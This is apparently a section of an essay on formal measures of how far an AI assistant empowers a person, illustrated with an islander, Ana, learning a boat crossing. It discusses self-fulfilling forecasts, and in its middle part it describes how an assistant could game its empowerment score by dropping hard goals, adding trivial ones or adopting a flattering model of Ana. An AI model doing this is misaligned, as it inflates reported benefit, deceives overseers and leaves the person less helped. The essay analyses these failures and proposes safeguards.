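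### Estimates that make themselves true

Now suppose the assistant makes a single forecast of Ana's success and trains her only if that forecast is above 0.5. If it forecasts 0.8, it trains her and her chance is 0.8. If it forecasts 0.2, it doesn't train her and her chance is 0.2. Either forecast would be correct, just as x = x² has two solutions.

Comparing forecasts with results will not reveal a problem. If the assistant forecasts a 0.2 chance of success for each of 100 islanders like Ana, it trains none of them and about 20 succeed, so an auditor would find the forecasts accurate. She would also find them accurate if the assistant had started with 0.8 and about 80 had succeeded.

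A different rule may allow no consistent forecast. Suppose the assistant trains only people it expects to fail. If it forecasts a 0.2 chance of success, it trains the person and the chance becomes 0.8. If it forecasts 0.8, it doesn't train them and the chance is 0.2, so neither forecast matches the chance that results from it.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of predictions that change what they predict, which they called "performative prediction". They call a prediction rule stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from using it. There can be several stable rules, but they proved that repeatedly updating the rule leads to a single stable one if the measure of error is well behaved and people's outcomes do not respond too strongly to the predictions.

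The strength of the assistant's response to its forecast matters. Suppose the assistant gives people more training the higher its forecast q, so that Ana's chance is 0.2 + 0.6q. Now only a forecast of 0.5 equals the chance it produces. If the assistant starts at 0.8 and keeps replacing its forecast with the success rate it observes, the forecast falls to 0.68, then 0.61, then 0.56, and continues towards 0.5. Each update leaves 60 per cent of the previous error. Under the original rule, a small change in the forecast around 0.5 moves Ana's chance from 0.2 to 0.8.

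A stable forecast does not always lead to a good result. The assistant in the last example settles at 0.5, although it could give everyone full training, which would give them a 0.8 chance of success. Perdomo and colleagues likewise distinguish stable rules from those that do best once we count the rules' own effects.

C(s,g) is still unambiguous because it takes the assistant's policy as given. The score is 0.2 if the assistant will not train Ana and 0.8 if it will. It would be a mistake to treat 0.2 as a fact about Ana alone and use it as a reason not to train her.

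Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a model used for making decisions will sometimes have to predict things that its predictions affect. They suggest asking it counterfactual questions. The assistant would ask how likely Ana is to succeed if it trains her and how likely if it does not, instead of asking whether she will succeed. It would get 0.8 and 0.2, and would no longer face a false choice between two forecasts. But an assistant that has never trained anyone has no record of what training does. It would have to train some people at random or rely on evidence from elsewhere.

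### Convenient goals and flattering models

An assistant can raise Ana's score by helping her or by changing how it calculates the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot that maximizes people's capability can game the choice of goal family. They say they examine this failure and a possible fix in a companion manuscript.

The formula determines which changes to the list of goals would raise the score. If the score is an average, the assistant can raise it by removing difficult goals. A year of lessons would raise Ana's average from 0.6 to 0.73, but removing the crossing from the list would raise it to 0.75 at once. Removing a goal never raises individual power, but adding an easy one can. Adding "stand on the quay", which Ana is certain to manage, raises her individual power from 0.42 to 1.23 bits, while the lessons would raise it only to 0.80. Non-obstruction is easier to satisfy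 if the assistant removes any goal that it would make harder to achieve.

We could stop the assistant from choosing the list of goals by making every state of the world model a goal. But the assistant might then prefer a model that records many details Ana can easily control, such as where she stands on the quay.

The assistant can also cheat through its model of how Ana behaves. If it assumes that she has lost most of her habit of turning back, her calculated chance of crossing rises from 0.3 to 0.7 without any lessons.

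This can happen without deceit. If designers try five models of human behaviour and keep the one under which their system seems to empower people most, they will tend to choose the model that overrates people the most.

The system's own actions can also bias the evidence. In Heitzig and Potham's account, the system's actions affect the people around it, and its observations of those people feed back into its models. Suppose an assistant cancels Ana's outings whenever the forecast is bad. It repeatedly sees her handle the boat well and concludes that she rarely turns back. That is true of the outings it permits, and will stay true as long as it cancels the others, but we can learn little from it about the crossing.

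A partial remedy is to have different people build the behaviour model, judge it only by how well it predicts, and prevent the assistant from changing it. Even then, good predictions would be reassuring only about goals that people pursue. Testing the model's predictions about Ana in a squall, for example, would require taking her out in one.

### Fixing the inputs in advance

We can break all these circles by stipulating the inputs. If we write down Ana's situation, the goals, what she would do for each one, how everyone else would act and how to combine the scores, we can calculate her power without already knowing it. We do not have to define wanting if someone supplies π(s,g) as a table, or manipulation if someone supplies a list of forbidden methods.

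The price is that every result is relative to the inputs. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept this for their own results.

A measurement can be relative without being faulty. Speeds are relative, but we can convert one observer's measurements into another's if we know how fast both are moving. We can't convert a total score based on the elders' list of goals into one based on Ana's in this way. We would have to recalculate it from the separate scores, so it is better to publish those along with the total.

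Some conclusions hold under many stipulations. Burning Ana's boat makes her worse off on any list of goals that includes the crossing and excludes anything the fire makes easier, whether her chance of crossing was 0.3 or 0.7. Whether a grant or a new boat is better for her depends on the list, which a single figure would not show.

The stipulations need to be reasonably accurate as well as explicit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest refining the model of a person through interaction and bounding its error, so that their guarantees would carry over to the actual person. For example, if each of Ana's calculated scores was within 0.05 of the true one, her average would be too. But an error bound makes sense only if the crossing has a true score, which requires us to have already settled when the imagined Ana starts, how much she wants to go and what the harbour master does.

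Those choices will have to change, because Ana will learn new things and a table that describes her today will be wrong in five years. If nobody updates it, the assistant will keep helping her as she was five years earlier. The assistant could again inflate its own score if it updated the table itself, so someone else has to make the changes, preferably someone who gains nothing from a higher score. Ana should be able to object to those changes.
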